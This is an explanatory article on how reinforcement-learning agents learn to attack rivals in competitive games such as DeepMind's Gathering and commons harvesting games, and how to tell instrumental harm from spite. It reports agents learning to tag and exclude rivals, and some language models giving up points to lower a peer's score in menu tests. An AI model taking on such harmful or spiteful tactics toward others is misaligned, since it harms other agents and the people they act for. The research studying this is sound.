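# Aggression and harming of opponents learned in competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning

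## How agents learn to harm each other, and what counts as aggression or spite

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn in a shared environment, so each program's actions affect the scores the others can get. Some programs trained this way have learned to cooperate, while others have learned to attack, disable or exploit their rivals, including in games that gave no points for attacking.

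Most of the early evidence comes from small simulated worlds, but language models now train on contests too. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new two-player games in which one side can win only if the other loses, then trained smaller models on play from these games. One model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9. Imitating a larger model's play raised the score to 62.5, and playing against itself added the rest. Results like these give developers a reason to train models on many contests, regardless of what else the models may learn from them.

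Agents also interact after training. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes platforms where agents acting for different users compete for appointment slots or chances to bid, and the agents of well-resourced users might take most of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that competitive training could select for bad dispositions as well as for skills. An agent that knocks out a rival in a training game may have learned a tactic that works only in that game, or a tendency that will carry over to other settings. The two look the same on a recording, so much of the work is determining the attack's purpose.

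### How an agent learns an attack that nobody rewarded

An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and learns from the results. For example, an agent might be in an orchard laid out on a grid, where it sees the squares around it and can move, turn or fire a beam straight ahead at each step. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and training pushes it to accumulate reward. Its policy is the learned rule that determines what it does based on what it sees. A very simple policy would be to step towards the nearest apple and never fire. In practice, the policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, not written out as explicit instructions.

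*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the field's central idea as specifying what the agent should want, without prescribing exactly how it should behave. The second part matters most for harm, because a reward of 1 per apple, for example, includes no instruction either to hurt other agents or to leave them alone.

Training aims at the whole stream of future reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less:

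r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Because later rewards count, an action that earns nothing immediately can still lead to a higher total than the alternatives. Suppose the agent can fire a beam that removes a second agent from the orchard for a while, a move known as tagging. Early in training the agent tries actions at random and occasionally tags the other one. The hit itself earns 0, but over the next few dozen steps the agent has the trees to itself, its total is higher than usual, and the update makes firing in that situation a little more likely. Over enough repetitions the agent learns to aim, and it can do so without any concept of an enemy or even of another agent.

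### Learning alongside other learners

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This avoids having to value every combination of the agents' actions separately, which would be impractical even for ten agents with five actions each, since the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that they have 9,765,625 joint actions. However, the other agents change as they learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that treating them as part of the environment is correct exactly while their policies stay frozen. If agent A learns to tag, standing in the open in the orchard becomes dangerous for agent B, and B's best policy shifts, perhaps to dodging or to firing first. Attacks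 can therefore spread among independent learners without any of them reasoning about the others.

In self-play, an agent's co-player (any other agent in the same game, whether ally or opponent) is a copy or an earlier version of itself. A noughts-and-crosses program, for instance, plays both X and O. Li and colleagues score each game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and compute the update for each side in turn, holding the other side's moves fixed. They have to treat the sides separately because the two scores average to zero in every game, so the average would provide no learning signal. The opponent improves together with the learner, which makes the method appealing.

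The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing only their own) when the game is zero-sum and nothing is hidden from the players, but that in other games it can cycle between strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a program trained against one that always plays rock learns to play paper, and the next program learns to play scissors. A policy from such a cycle may beat the opponent it trained against and still be easy for a new opponent to exploit.

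Whether an agent benefits from harming another depends largely on how their rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or noughts and crosses, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Anything that makes the rival worse off makes the agent better off, so it is unsurprising when an agent learns to attack. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) distinguishes these games from cooperative ones, where all agents share one reward, and from mixed-motive games, where each agent has its own reward and their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

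The standard small example of mixed motives is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), two suspects each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both testify than if both stay silent. The orchard can have the same structure, spread over hundreds of steps, because two agents can either pick side by side or spend their time shooting. A sequential social dilemma is a game like this, played over many steps, in which selfish policies benefit the individual but harm the group.

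Designers have some choice about which kind of game they set. For example, one of the three templates behind the *GameSmith* games is a negotiation over resources. Both parties to a negotiation can ordinarily come away better off, but the scoring turns this one into a contest with at most one winner.

### Aggression, instrumental harm and spite

Aggression is behaviour that attacks, disables or removes a co-player, whatever the reason for it. It is easy to measure, for example by counting shots. Instrumental harm is harm an agent does to increase its own reward, such as tagging a rival to get at the apples. Spite is harm for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions, and distinguishes this from punishing someone for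 instrumental reasons. Words like "motivation" are awkward when applied to a small neural network, but they can still be useful if they refer to behaviour, namely what the agent will give up to do harm that brings it nothing else.

To tell instrumental harm from spite, an experimenter could make harming an opponent reduce the agent's own reward, remove every way the agent could benefit from the harm, and see whether the agent stops.

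Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, ran a test of this sort on people. Each of 346 participants could spend up to 10 points, which were worth money, on an anonymous partner. Each point spent either added 3 to the partner's score or took 3 away. Participants knew that they would decide only once and that the partner could not respond. To harm the partner, 8.38% spent points, while 66.47% spent them to help and about a quarter did nothing. The 8.38% figure may be too high, since only 9 of the 16 spiteful participants who were later asked what they had done, and answered, described it correctly. The option to help also matters, because people who can only harm or do nothing may choose harm simply for its novelty.

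Harm counts as spite only if the agent causing it loses overall, which is hard to establish and which biologists have misjudged. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) re-examines models in which animals hold territories larger than they need, which earlier writers had classed as spite. The extra ground lowers the owner's fertility, but it also reduces the competition that the owner's offspring will face. Once that benefit is counted, the behaviour is selfish. The benefit is largest in small groups, and two agents in an orchard are the smallest possible group. An agent that stops picking to chase a rival appears to give up reward just to do harm, but it may gain more later from the reduced competition.

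Harm that carries no penalty for the actor is easier to arrange but harder to interpret. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, ran auctions in which losing bidders could raise the price the winner paid, at no cost or risk to themselves. Bidders could not tell whether a rival had done this to them, so they could not retaliate. But a bidder with nothing at stake might enter any number, so indifference could produce some of the same bids. Kimbrough and Reiss addressed this concern by showing that the bids were clustered rather than scattered, with nearly 70% doing either no harm or the most harm possible. Similarly, if firing the beam carries no penalty, training gives an agent little reason to stop, and a raw count of shots may include many that are not evidence of aggression or spite.

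A wish to be ahead is easy to mistake for spite. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that what looks like spite in people can serve to equalise or raise the punisher's payoff or status relative to the target's. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, met the same ambiguity when they offered language models menus of points for the model and a peer. The options in one menu were (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6), with the model's own points first. A model that takes the last option instead of the first gives up 6 points and leaves the peer 13 lower, but it also turns a deficit of 2 into a lead of 5, so either preference could explain the choice. In another menu the gap is the same for every option, so a model that takes fewer points gains no lead and achieves only a lower score for the peer. Across the experiments, some models gave up points to cut a peer's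 advantage, while others took the most for themselves. Giving up points in a prompt is only a weak form of sacrifice, though, since the model loses nothing real.

A trained agent may also harm a rival out of habit. Its policy acts on what it observes, which often does not include the reward. If a tester removes the benefit of tagging but changes nothing the agent can see, the agent will keep tagging whether or not the harm was instrumental. A fairer test varies something the agent can see and has encountered in training, such as whether the trees are bare or full of apples. If the agent tags only when the trees are bare, it is probably tagging to get the apples. If it keeps tagging when they are full, even after long training in those conditions and even though tagging lowers its score, the behavior needs another explanation. This kind of test is impossible in a zero-sum game, because the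 rival's loss is always the agent's gain.

### When tagging pays: an illustration

The numbers in this example are an illustration and not a result. Apples appear in the orchard at a rate of L per step, and each agent can collect at most m per step. Two agents who pick side by side split the supply, so each gets min(m, L/2), the smaller of its capacity and its share. An agent alone gets min(m, L). To tag, an agent gives up picking for k steps while it aims, and the hit then removes the rival for N steps. If the agent's reward is its own apples and nothing else, tagging pays when

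N × [min(m, L) − min(m, L/2)] > k × min(m, L/2)

The left side is the extra picking the agent does while the rival is away, and the right side is the picking it misses while it aims.

Suppose an agent can pick at most m = 0.5 apples per step, and tagging a rival takes k = 5 steps and removes it for N = 25. When apples are scarce, at a supply of L = 0.4 per step, the agent picks 0.2 per step with the rival present and 0.4 alone, so tagging gains it 25 × 0.2 = 5 apples and loses it 5 × 0.2 = 1. At L = 1.2, the agent picks at full capacity even with the rival present, so tagging gains nothing and loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 apples. Tagging stops being worthwhile at L ≈ 0.83, slightly before there is enough for both. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives much the same reason why agents in its apple-gathering game did not learn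 to attack when apples were very plentiful, namely that the apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

If we change only the reward, so that it equals the agent's own apples minus the rival's, every apple the rival misses counts as a gain for the agent. At L = 1.2, the tagged rival misses 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 apples, so tagging is now worthwhile even in an orchard with more apples than the two agents can pick.

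| Apples per step | Change in agent's own apples | Change in rival's apples | Change in agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.4 | +4 | −5 | +9 |
| L = 1.2 | −2.5 | −12.5 | +10 |

Tagging can also increase an agent's reward when the game is not purely competitive. If the reward is the agent's own apples minus w times the rival's, tagging at L = 1.2 increases it when w exceeds k/N, which is 0.2 with these numbers.

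The sums leave out any extra apples the rival collects while the agent aims. At L = 1.2 this makes no difference, because the rival is already picking as fast as it can. At L = 0.4 the rival would collect one extra apple over those 5 steps, and the lead would grow by 8 instead of 9. The example also assumes that every shot lands, that unpicked apples do not pile up, that later apples count as much as early ones, and that the rival never shoots back.

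Scarcity and relative objectives are therefore separate causes of harm, and a remedy for one may not address the other. More apples will make an agent less aggressive if its reward is its own harvest, but not if its reward is its lead over a rival or if its training scheme keeps whichever agent finishes on top. Macé and colleagues advise against such schemes for this reason. The test for spite can also easily mislead when applied to an agent rewarded for its lead. Someone who counted only apples would see the agent give up 2.5 of its own to deprive a rival of 12.5, with nothing in return, even though it gained 10 by the reward it was trained on.

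## Two agents competing for apples

The orchard in the examples above is a simplified version of Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built at DeepMind, Google's AI company. They wanted to know when agents rewarded only for their own apples would fight over them. They reported in 2017 that this depends partly on the orchard and partly on the agents.

### The game and its agents

The rules are the same as in the orchard, with a reward of 1 per apple and a beam that fires straight ahead, except that tagging a rival takes two hits. Picked apples and tagged agents each return after a fixed number of steps. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's reward, so Leibo and colleagues conclude that the only possible reason to tag is competition for apples.

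Each agent sees an image of its surroundings, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, with itself in blue and its rival in red. The image does not show either agent's score. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, shoot, or stand still.

The agents learn with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. If the action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training adjusts the estimate like this:

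Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which uses the reward received, r, and the value of the best next action, a′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. A shot that removes the rival earns no immediate reward (r = 0), so its estimated value can rise only through the value of the next state, s′, where the rival is absent.

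During training the agents also act at random, on every step at first and on one step in ten by the end. One in eight of those random actions is a shot, so at that point even an agent that had learned never to fire would shoot about once every 80 steps.

### What made the agents fire more

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents under each combination for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. They measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

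Agents fired more when apples were slower to return and when a tagged rival stayed away for longer. Both results fit the break-even calculation for the orchard. The paper calls removal time "conflict-cost", which is a little confusing because a longer removal harms the target but encourages the shooter to fire by giving it more time alone with the apples.

The differences between conditions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where beam use did change with further training, it almost always went up.

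*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) gives some independent support for the effect of removal time, using a very different simulation in which populations of agents evolve while foraging and fighting. Halving the damage of an attack, so that one blow no longer killed, considerably reduced the number of attacks per agent. In both simulations, agents attacked less when an attack did less to remove a competitor.

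### Greed, fear and the definition of a social dilemma

Aggression could be common in Gathering without the game being a social dilemma. To check whether it is one, Leibo and colleagues used four payoffs from the theory of the Prisoner's Dilemma. R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (for "sucker"). A game with these payoffs is a social dilemma if:

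- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection
- R > S, so cooperating with a cooperator is better than being exploited
- 2R > T + S, so players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other
- T > R or P > S, or both, so there is some reason to defect

The last condition covers two motives. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector, P − S. Three standard games combine them differently:

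| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The formal definition of a sequential social dilemma labels whole policies as cooperative or defecting, because no single action in a game like Gathering amounts to either. An agent takes a thousand small actions per episode, and where it stands may matter more than a shot that misses. The dilemma consists of a game with many states, a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones. The game qualifies if, from at least some starting states, the long-term payoffs of these policies satisfy the four conditions. Policies are sorted by a measure of behaviour, such as beam use. Those below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a second, higher threshold count as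 defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

To estimate the payoffs, Leibo and colleagues took low-aggression policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and high-aggression policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They paired these policies under each setting of the game. Two low-aggression policies gave an estimate of R, two high-aggression policies gave P, and a mixed pair gave S and T. They repeated the matches until the averages settled.

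Not every setting produced a social dilemma, but most of those that did were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival can take all the apples. Fear arises because an agent facing an aggressor does better by fighting back than by picking peacefully. Two aggressive agents tend to alternate in tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressor never gets.

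These payoffs depend on which policies play each other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested how well independently trained agents did with partners from other training runs that differed only in their random starting values. In a laser-tag game, where each tag earned a point, average reward fell by 34% on one small map and by 72% on a larger one. In an apple-gathering game without tagging, it fell by only 0.3%. Policies that tag opponents may therefore be partly fitted to the opponent they trained with, so the estimate of R in Gathering seems more reliable than the estimates involving an aggressive policy.

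Later papers have also adjusted the definition. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions separately for each agent, because two agents in the same game can face different payoffs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) calls a game a social dilemma if its worst Nash equilibrium gives the players less in total than the best joint policy would. This definition doesn't need labelled policies or thresholds, but it requires knowing the equilibria, which are hard to compute in games like Gathering.

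### Why larger networks fought in one game and cooperated in another

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents while keeping the game the same. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards, tagged more. Tagging takes time now and yields more apples only later, so agents with a low discount factor have less incentive to do it. An apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an immediate one at γ = 0.99, but only 0.07 at γ = 0.9. When apples were very plentiful, even agents with a high discount factor had no incentive to tag.

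Agents tagged each other less when the store of past experience they trained on held a million steps instead of 100,000. The paper's explanation is that a larger store contains more examples of the rival's behaviour, which helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim. If this is right, the agents became less aggressive because their targets were harder to hit, not because they learned restraint.

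The best-known result is that agents with larger neural networks tagged more. The default network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Leibo and colleagues noted in a blog post that the effect held however scarce the apples were. They attribute it to the difficulty of attacking. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but tagging the rival takes a more capable network because the agent has to track a moving target and line up the beam.

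Wolfpack, the other game in the study, produced the opposite result. Two agents play wolves chasing a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defecting in this game, though it doesn't involve attacking the other wolf. The agents learned to cooperate in two ways. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Larger bonuses for joint captures and a larger capture radius both made joint captures more common.

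In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Hunting alone is the easier policy in this game because it does not require keeping track of a partner. Larger networks therefore raised aggression in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack, even though both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems to be because larger networks could learn the harder policy in each game. Experimenters could test this more directly by widening the beam in Gathering, so that aiming is easy, and checking whether agents with small networks then tag as often as those with large ones.

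It therefore does not follow that smarter agents are more aggressive, even if network size fairly measures how smart these agents are. More capable agents can also do worse as a group without fighting. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that individual reinforcement learning increased the overloading of a shared resource when the resource was scarce.

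### Did the agents turn aggressive as the apples ran out?

Much of the press coverage misdescribed the experiment. ScienceAlert wrote that DeepMind's system adopts highly aggressive strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose", and that the agents turned on each other once the apples began to dwindle. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* likewise described a pair that started out peaceful and became hostile as the fruit pile shrank, though it correctly explained the difficulty of aiming and the contrast with Wolfpack. HuffPost UK's headline, *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*, left out the conditions.

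The time apples took to grow back was fixed for each training condition, so each agent trained with either scarce or plentiful apples throughout. A graph of aggression against scarcity therefore compares separately trained agents, and cannot show one agent becoming more aggressive as food runs out. DeepMind's own wording may have contributed to that misreading. In the blog post, Leibo and colleagues wrote that agents learn that tagging may be better "as the number of apples is reduced", which sounds like something that happens during a game.

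A trained agent might still fire more when it sees fewer apples. The test with bare and full trees described earlier could show whether it does, but averages over whole episodes cannot.

The idea that the agents attacked because they were losing has even less support. Gathering has no winner, and each agent is rewarded only for its own apples and cannot see its rival's score. IFLScience later published a more careful account that emphasised cooperation, but it too wrongly described each agent's task as gathering more apples than the other.

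Soon after the study came out, Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, offered the better reading that the agents would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy, and not out of fear, reflex or fun. Loukides went too far, however, in arguing that we learn nothing from the experiment. It may be unsurprising that agents use a weapon when doing so increases their reward, but we would not have known from the payoffs alone that agents with larger networks would fight more in Gathering and cooperate more in Wolfpack.

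Beam use is also only a proxy for harm, because it counts shots that miss and first hits with no second hit after them. An agent with poor aim could fire twenty beams without removing a rival that a more accurate agent would remove with two, so a higher rate of fire need not mean that the rival loses more apples. The time a rival spends out of the game is a closer measure of harm, and the number of apples it loses as a result is closer still.

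Successful tags can have mixed effects in other games. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses an orchard where overpicking slows regrowth, and notes that tagging can ease this dilemma by reducing the number of agents picking. This does not apply to Gathering, where each apple regrows on a timer.

### Later versions of the experiment

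Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, rebuilt Gathering and used a different learning algorithm. They kept the apples equally scarce and produced peaceful and aggressive policies by changing the reward. They rewarded some agents for their own apples alone, and others for their own apples plus half of their rival's. They then blended the two kinds of policy in different proportions and matched the blends against each other. An agent earned more by being less cooperative, whatever its opponent did, but the pair earned most when both cooperated. These payoffs again form a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the earlier finding does not depend on using scarcity to produce the aggressive policies.

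Wang and colleagues also built an agent that estimates how cooperative its opponent is, mainly from how often the opponent fires, and responds by being slightly more cooperative. When two of these agents started out aggressive, they came to cooperate fully. Fighting is therefore not inevitable even when the payoffs for always-peaceful and always-aggressive policies form a Prisoner's Dilemma, because those payoffs don't account for agents that adjust to their opponent's behavior.

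How much agents fight can also depend on small programming decisions. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version of Gathering in which two agents could tag each other in the same step. The agents learned to keep each other out of the game, so neither could earn anything. The researchers treated this as an error and changed the rule. Someone who saw only how often the agents fired under the original rule might have mistaken the result for extreme hostility.

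A game's payoffs alone do not determine what agents learn in it. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on a five-by-five grid where they could hunt a stag together for 25 points each or gather plants for 2. An agent that met the stag alone lost a point. The eight versions of the game differed in whether the agents and the stag started in random places and whether the stag moved at random or towards the nearest agent. In three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, agents settled almost entirely on gathering plants. In the other five versions, they often hunted together.

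Yasir and colleagues then took the three versions where cooperation had failed and first trained agents without any reward for plants. When they restored that reward, the agents kept hunting together much of the time, so cooperation had been possible all along. Matching the two kinds of policy, as in the Gathering study, gave these payoffs for the first player:

| Version with a randomly moving stag | R | P | S | T |
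|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag start in fixed places | 15.29 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 2.02 |
| Only agents start in random places | 10.76 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| Agents and stag start in random places | 8.38 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 1.96 |

All three are Stag Hunts, with fear but no greed. In these games, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one agents reach can depend on their early training. This applies only partly to Gathering, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma an agent gains by defecting even against a cooperator. Still, the behaviour agents show at the end of a single training scheme may not be the only behaviour a game allows.

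Researchers have since brought language models into games of this kind. In one game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), each of five agents receives a prompt stating that only its own points count, and each can fire a short beam. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, instead had language models write policies as code for a ten-agent version of Gathering, then revise the code based on its performance. One program divided the orchard into territories and never fired. It earned more than another program that included routines for chasing and shooting wounded opponents, but the two also divided the territory differently, so not firing may not explain the whole difference.

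The combat routines are odd, because the prompt stated that all ten agents would run the same code and asked for the highest reward per agent. A program would gain little under that objective by shooting a copy of itself. But the prompt also called the other agents "rivals" and supplied a function named "exploitative_action", which may have suggested fighting. The peaceful program is not evidence that self-interested agents would stay peaceful. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) points out that, in a similar method, this kind of cooperation comes from optimising all the agents together, and a single agent might still do better by not cooperating.

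## Twelve agents harvesting a shared resource

In Gathering, apples grew back on a timer, however heavily the agents picked them. Fisheries and pastures differ because heavy use leaves less stock to regrow. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), also from DeepMind, put twelve agents in an apple game with this feature. These agents also learned to fight, but as a group they collected more apples while fighting than in the peaceful period just before.

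### The commons game and its four measures

At each step of the commons game, an empty site can grow a new apple. The chance depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

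In a patch of five sites shaped like a plus sign, each site is within two squares of all the others. An agent that always leaves three apples has two empty sites, each with a 0.05 chance of regrowth per step, and can pick about 100 apples over a 1,000-step episode. If it leaves only two apples, it gets about 30. If it picks all five, no more grow until the next episode.

A lone agent benefits from its own restraint, and Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone on a small map learned a nearly optimal policy. With twelve agents, an apple that one agent leaves may go to another agent. Each agent has reason to pick quickly, even though they would all collect more if they all waited. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

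Agents can also tag each other. A single hit removes the target for 25 steps, and neither agent gains or loses reward from the hit itself. As in Gathering, each agent learns independently with a small Q-network.

Individual scores give little information about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures, each averaged over episodes. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i.

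- Efficiency is ΣRᵢ / T, the reward the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking gives about 500 in a 1,000-step episode, and an early rush gives less.
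- Peace is (NT − time-out steps) / T, where the time-out steps are added up over all agents.

Peace is the average number of agents in play. Twelve agents have 12,000 agent-steps in an episode. If they land 120 tags, they lose 120 × 25 = 3,000 of those steps, and peace falls from 12 to 9. Unlike the rate of fire used in Gathering, peace accounts for the time that targets spend out of the game, though it doesn't show who tagged them. Gallego scored the language models' programs for Gathering with the same four measures.

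### Peace, collapse and conflict

Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were poor at finding them, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches and to stop tagging. This fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which tagging wastes time when apples are plentiful. Tagging also gains an agent less in a large group, since ten other agents can take the apples that the target would have picked. Some of the early rise in peace may have come from the agents taking fewer random actions, and so firing fewer random shots, as training went on.

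From about episode 900, the agents were skilled enough at harvesting to strip the orchard by around the middle of each episode. As a result, at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. They did not attack each other during this period.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover at about episode 1,500, when the agents discovered tagging. They first tagged each other when apples were very scarce, to take apples a rival would otherwise have taken. This matches the press story of agents turning on each other as the apples ran out more closely than anything in Gathering does. With more training, they also tagged each other when apples were more and more plentiful.

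An agent in this game can benefit from tagging a rival even when apples are plentiful. A rival that enters a full patch may strip it for the rest of the episode, so an agent that removes the rival early protects its own future harvest. The test suggested earlier, checking whether an agent still tags when the trees are full, would therefore be misleading here, because it could mistake self-interest for spite. A tester would need an orchard where apples regrow regardless of how many remain.

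Peace is the number of agents in play. As it fell, efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer agents harvesting at once. The remaining agents could pick freely with less risk of exhausting the apples, even if none of them had learned restraint.

When the researchers disabled tagging, sustainability ended up considerably lower and the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. This is good evidence that tagging preserved the orchard. It doesn't show that tagging did so only by reducing the number of agents harvesting, because tagging also lets agents guard particular patches. Removing agents at random, at the same rate as tagging did, would separate the two effects.

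Group size also mattered in a simulation described in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026). Agents could water and weed a valuable crop or forage for poorer food. They learned to farm only in groups of up to about five, because in larger groups too many agents ate the crop without tending it. The researchers set the group size, and no agent had to attack another to keep it small.

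### Territory and walls

Perolat and colleagues ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could tag, to see whether it would guard a patch. That agent learned to keep the others out of one area. It kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. It also roamed over less of the map than they did and collected more apples.

The tagger had in effect turned part of a shared resource into private property, so it had the same reason to harvest with restraint as an agent living alone. This harm was instrumental, but it served to protect future harvests rather than just to get the next apple. However, the other agents had no way to fight back, so the experiment shows what exclusion can achieve but not how often evenly matched agents would manage to exclude each other.

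In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and walls divided most of the maps into regions. Three maps had identical apples and differed only in their walls. One had a single entrance per region, another had three entrances per region, and the third had no walls. A fourth map had a single entrance per region, and apples grew more densely in one region.

Rewards were more unequal on the maps with single entrances, where one agent could more easily keep the others out. The first agent to learn to do this took a large share of the apples. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally productive, but lasted when one region was richer. Learning early brought no advantage on the maps with several entrances or no walls. All the agents had the same abilities and learning method, so the one that was best at excluding others may just have been the luckiest.

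### Whether aggression lowers group welfare

Perolat and colleagues also asked what an agent gains by tagging, given what the others do. They used a Schelling diagram, which plots the average return from each of two choices, here a policy that tags and one that doesn't, against the number of other players making one of them. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma games, uses the same kind of diagram.

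After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers no matter how many other agents tagged. Tagging was therefore a dominant strategy, and in the only Nash equilibrium all twelve agents tag. But the group collected the most when five agents tagged and seven did not. Some tagging helped the group, but self-interested agents would tag more than was best for it.

The diagram also shows that after 500 episodes, each agent that gave up tagging lowered everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents had already stopped tagging, another agent stopping helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers could hold the good patches while the non-taggers crowded into what was left.

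So aggression does not always lower group welfare. However, the comparison covers only two kinds of policy, and neither involves an agreement to leave apples on the trees. Tagging helped relative to peaceful overharvesting, but twelve peaceful agents that each spared a few apples per patch might do better than any mixture in the diagram. Stopping the attacks would not be enough to produce this restraint. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, agents trained in a similar orchard with a penalty for firing never fire but still harvest unsustainably.

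The effects of firing also depend on which agents are hit. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) used a version of the game in which the shooter loses 1 point for firing and the target loses 50 if hit. Agents were linked in networks, and each was rewarded partly for its neighbours' harvests. In most networks, at least one of the agents with the most neighbours fired unusually often while collecting few apples itself. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishing overharvesters to protect the group's apples. Data on which agents these frequent shooters hit would test that interpretation more directly than their firing counts and rewards do.

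In a star-shaped network, the central agent learned this behaviour in only two of five training runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired indiscriminately to get more apples for themselves, and the group's return was lower than in any other network.

Bairagya and Chakraborty (2026), in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, reach a related conclusion from a mathematical model of ant colonies. Some of the ants work and others only reproduce, and a colony overrun by these cheaters collapses. In the model, hostility kills a fraction h of all immigrants, whether workers or cheaters. It can prevent one route to extinction if

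h × (cheater migration rate − worker migration rate) > |S|

where |S| is what a worker loses by cooperating with a cheater. Hostility helps because cheaters migrate more, so indiscriminate killing still falls mainly on them. If both types migrated equally, the left side would be zero and hostility would give no protection of this kind.

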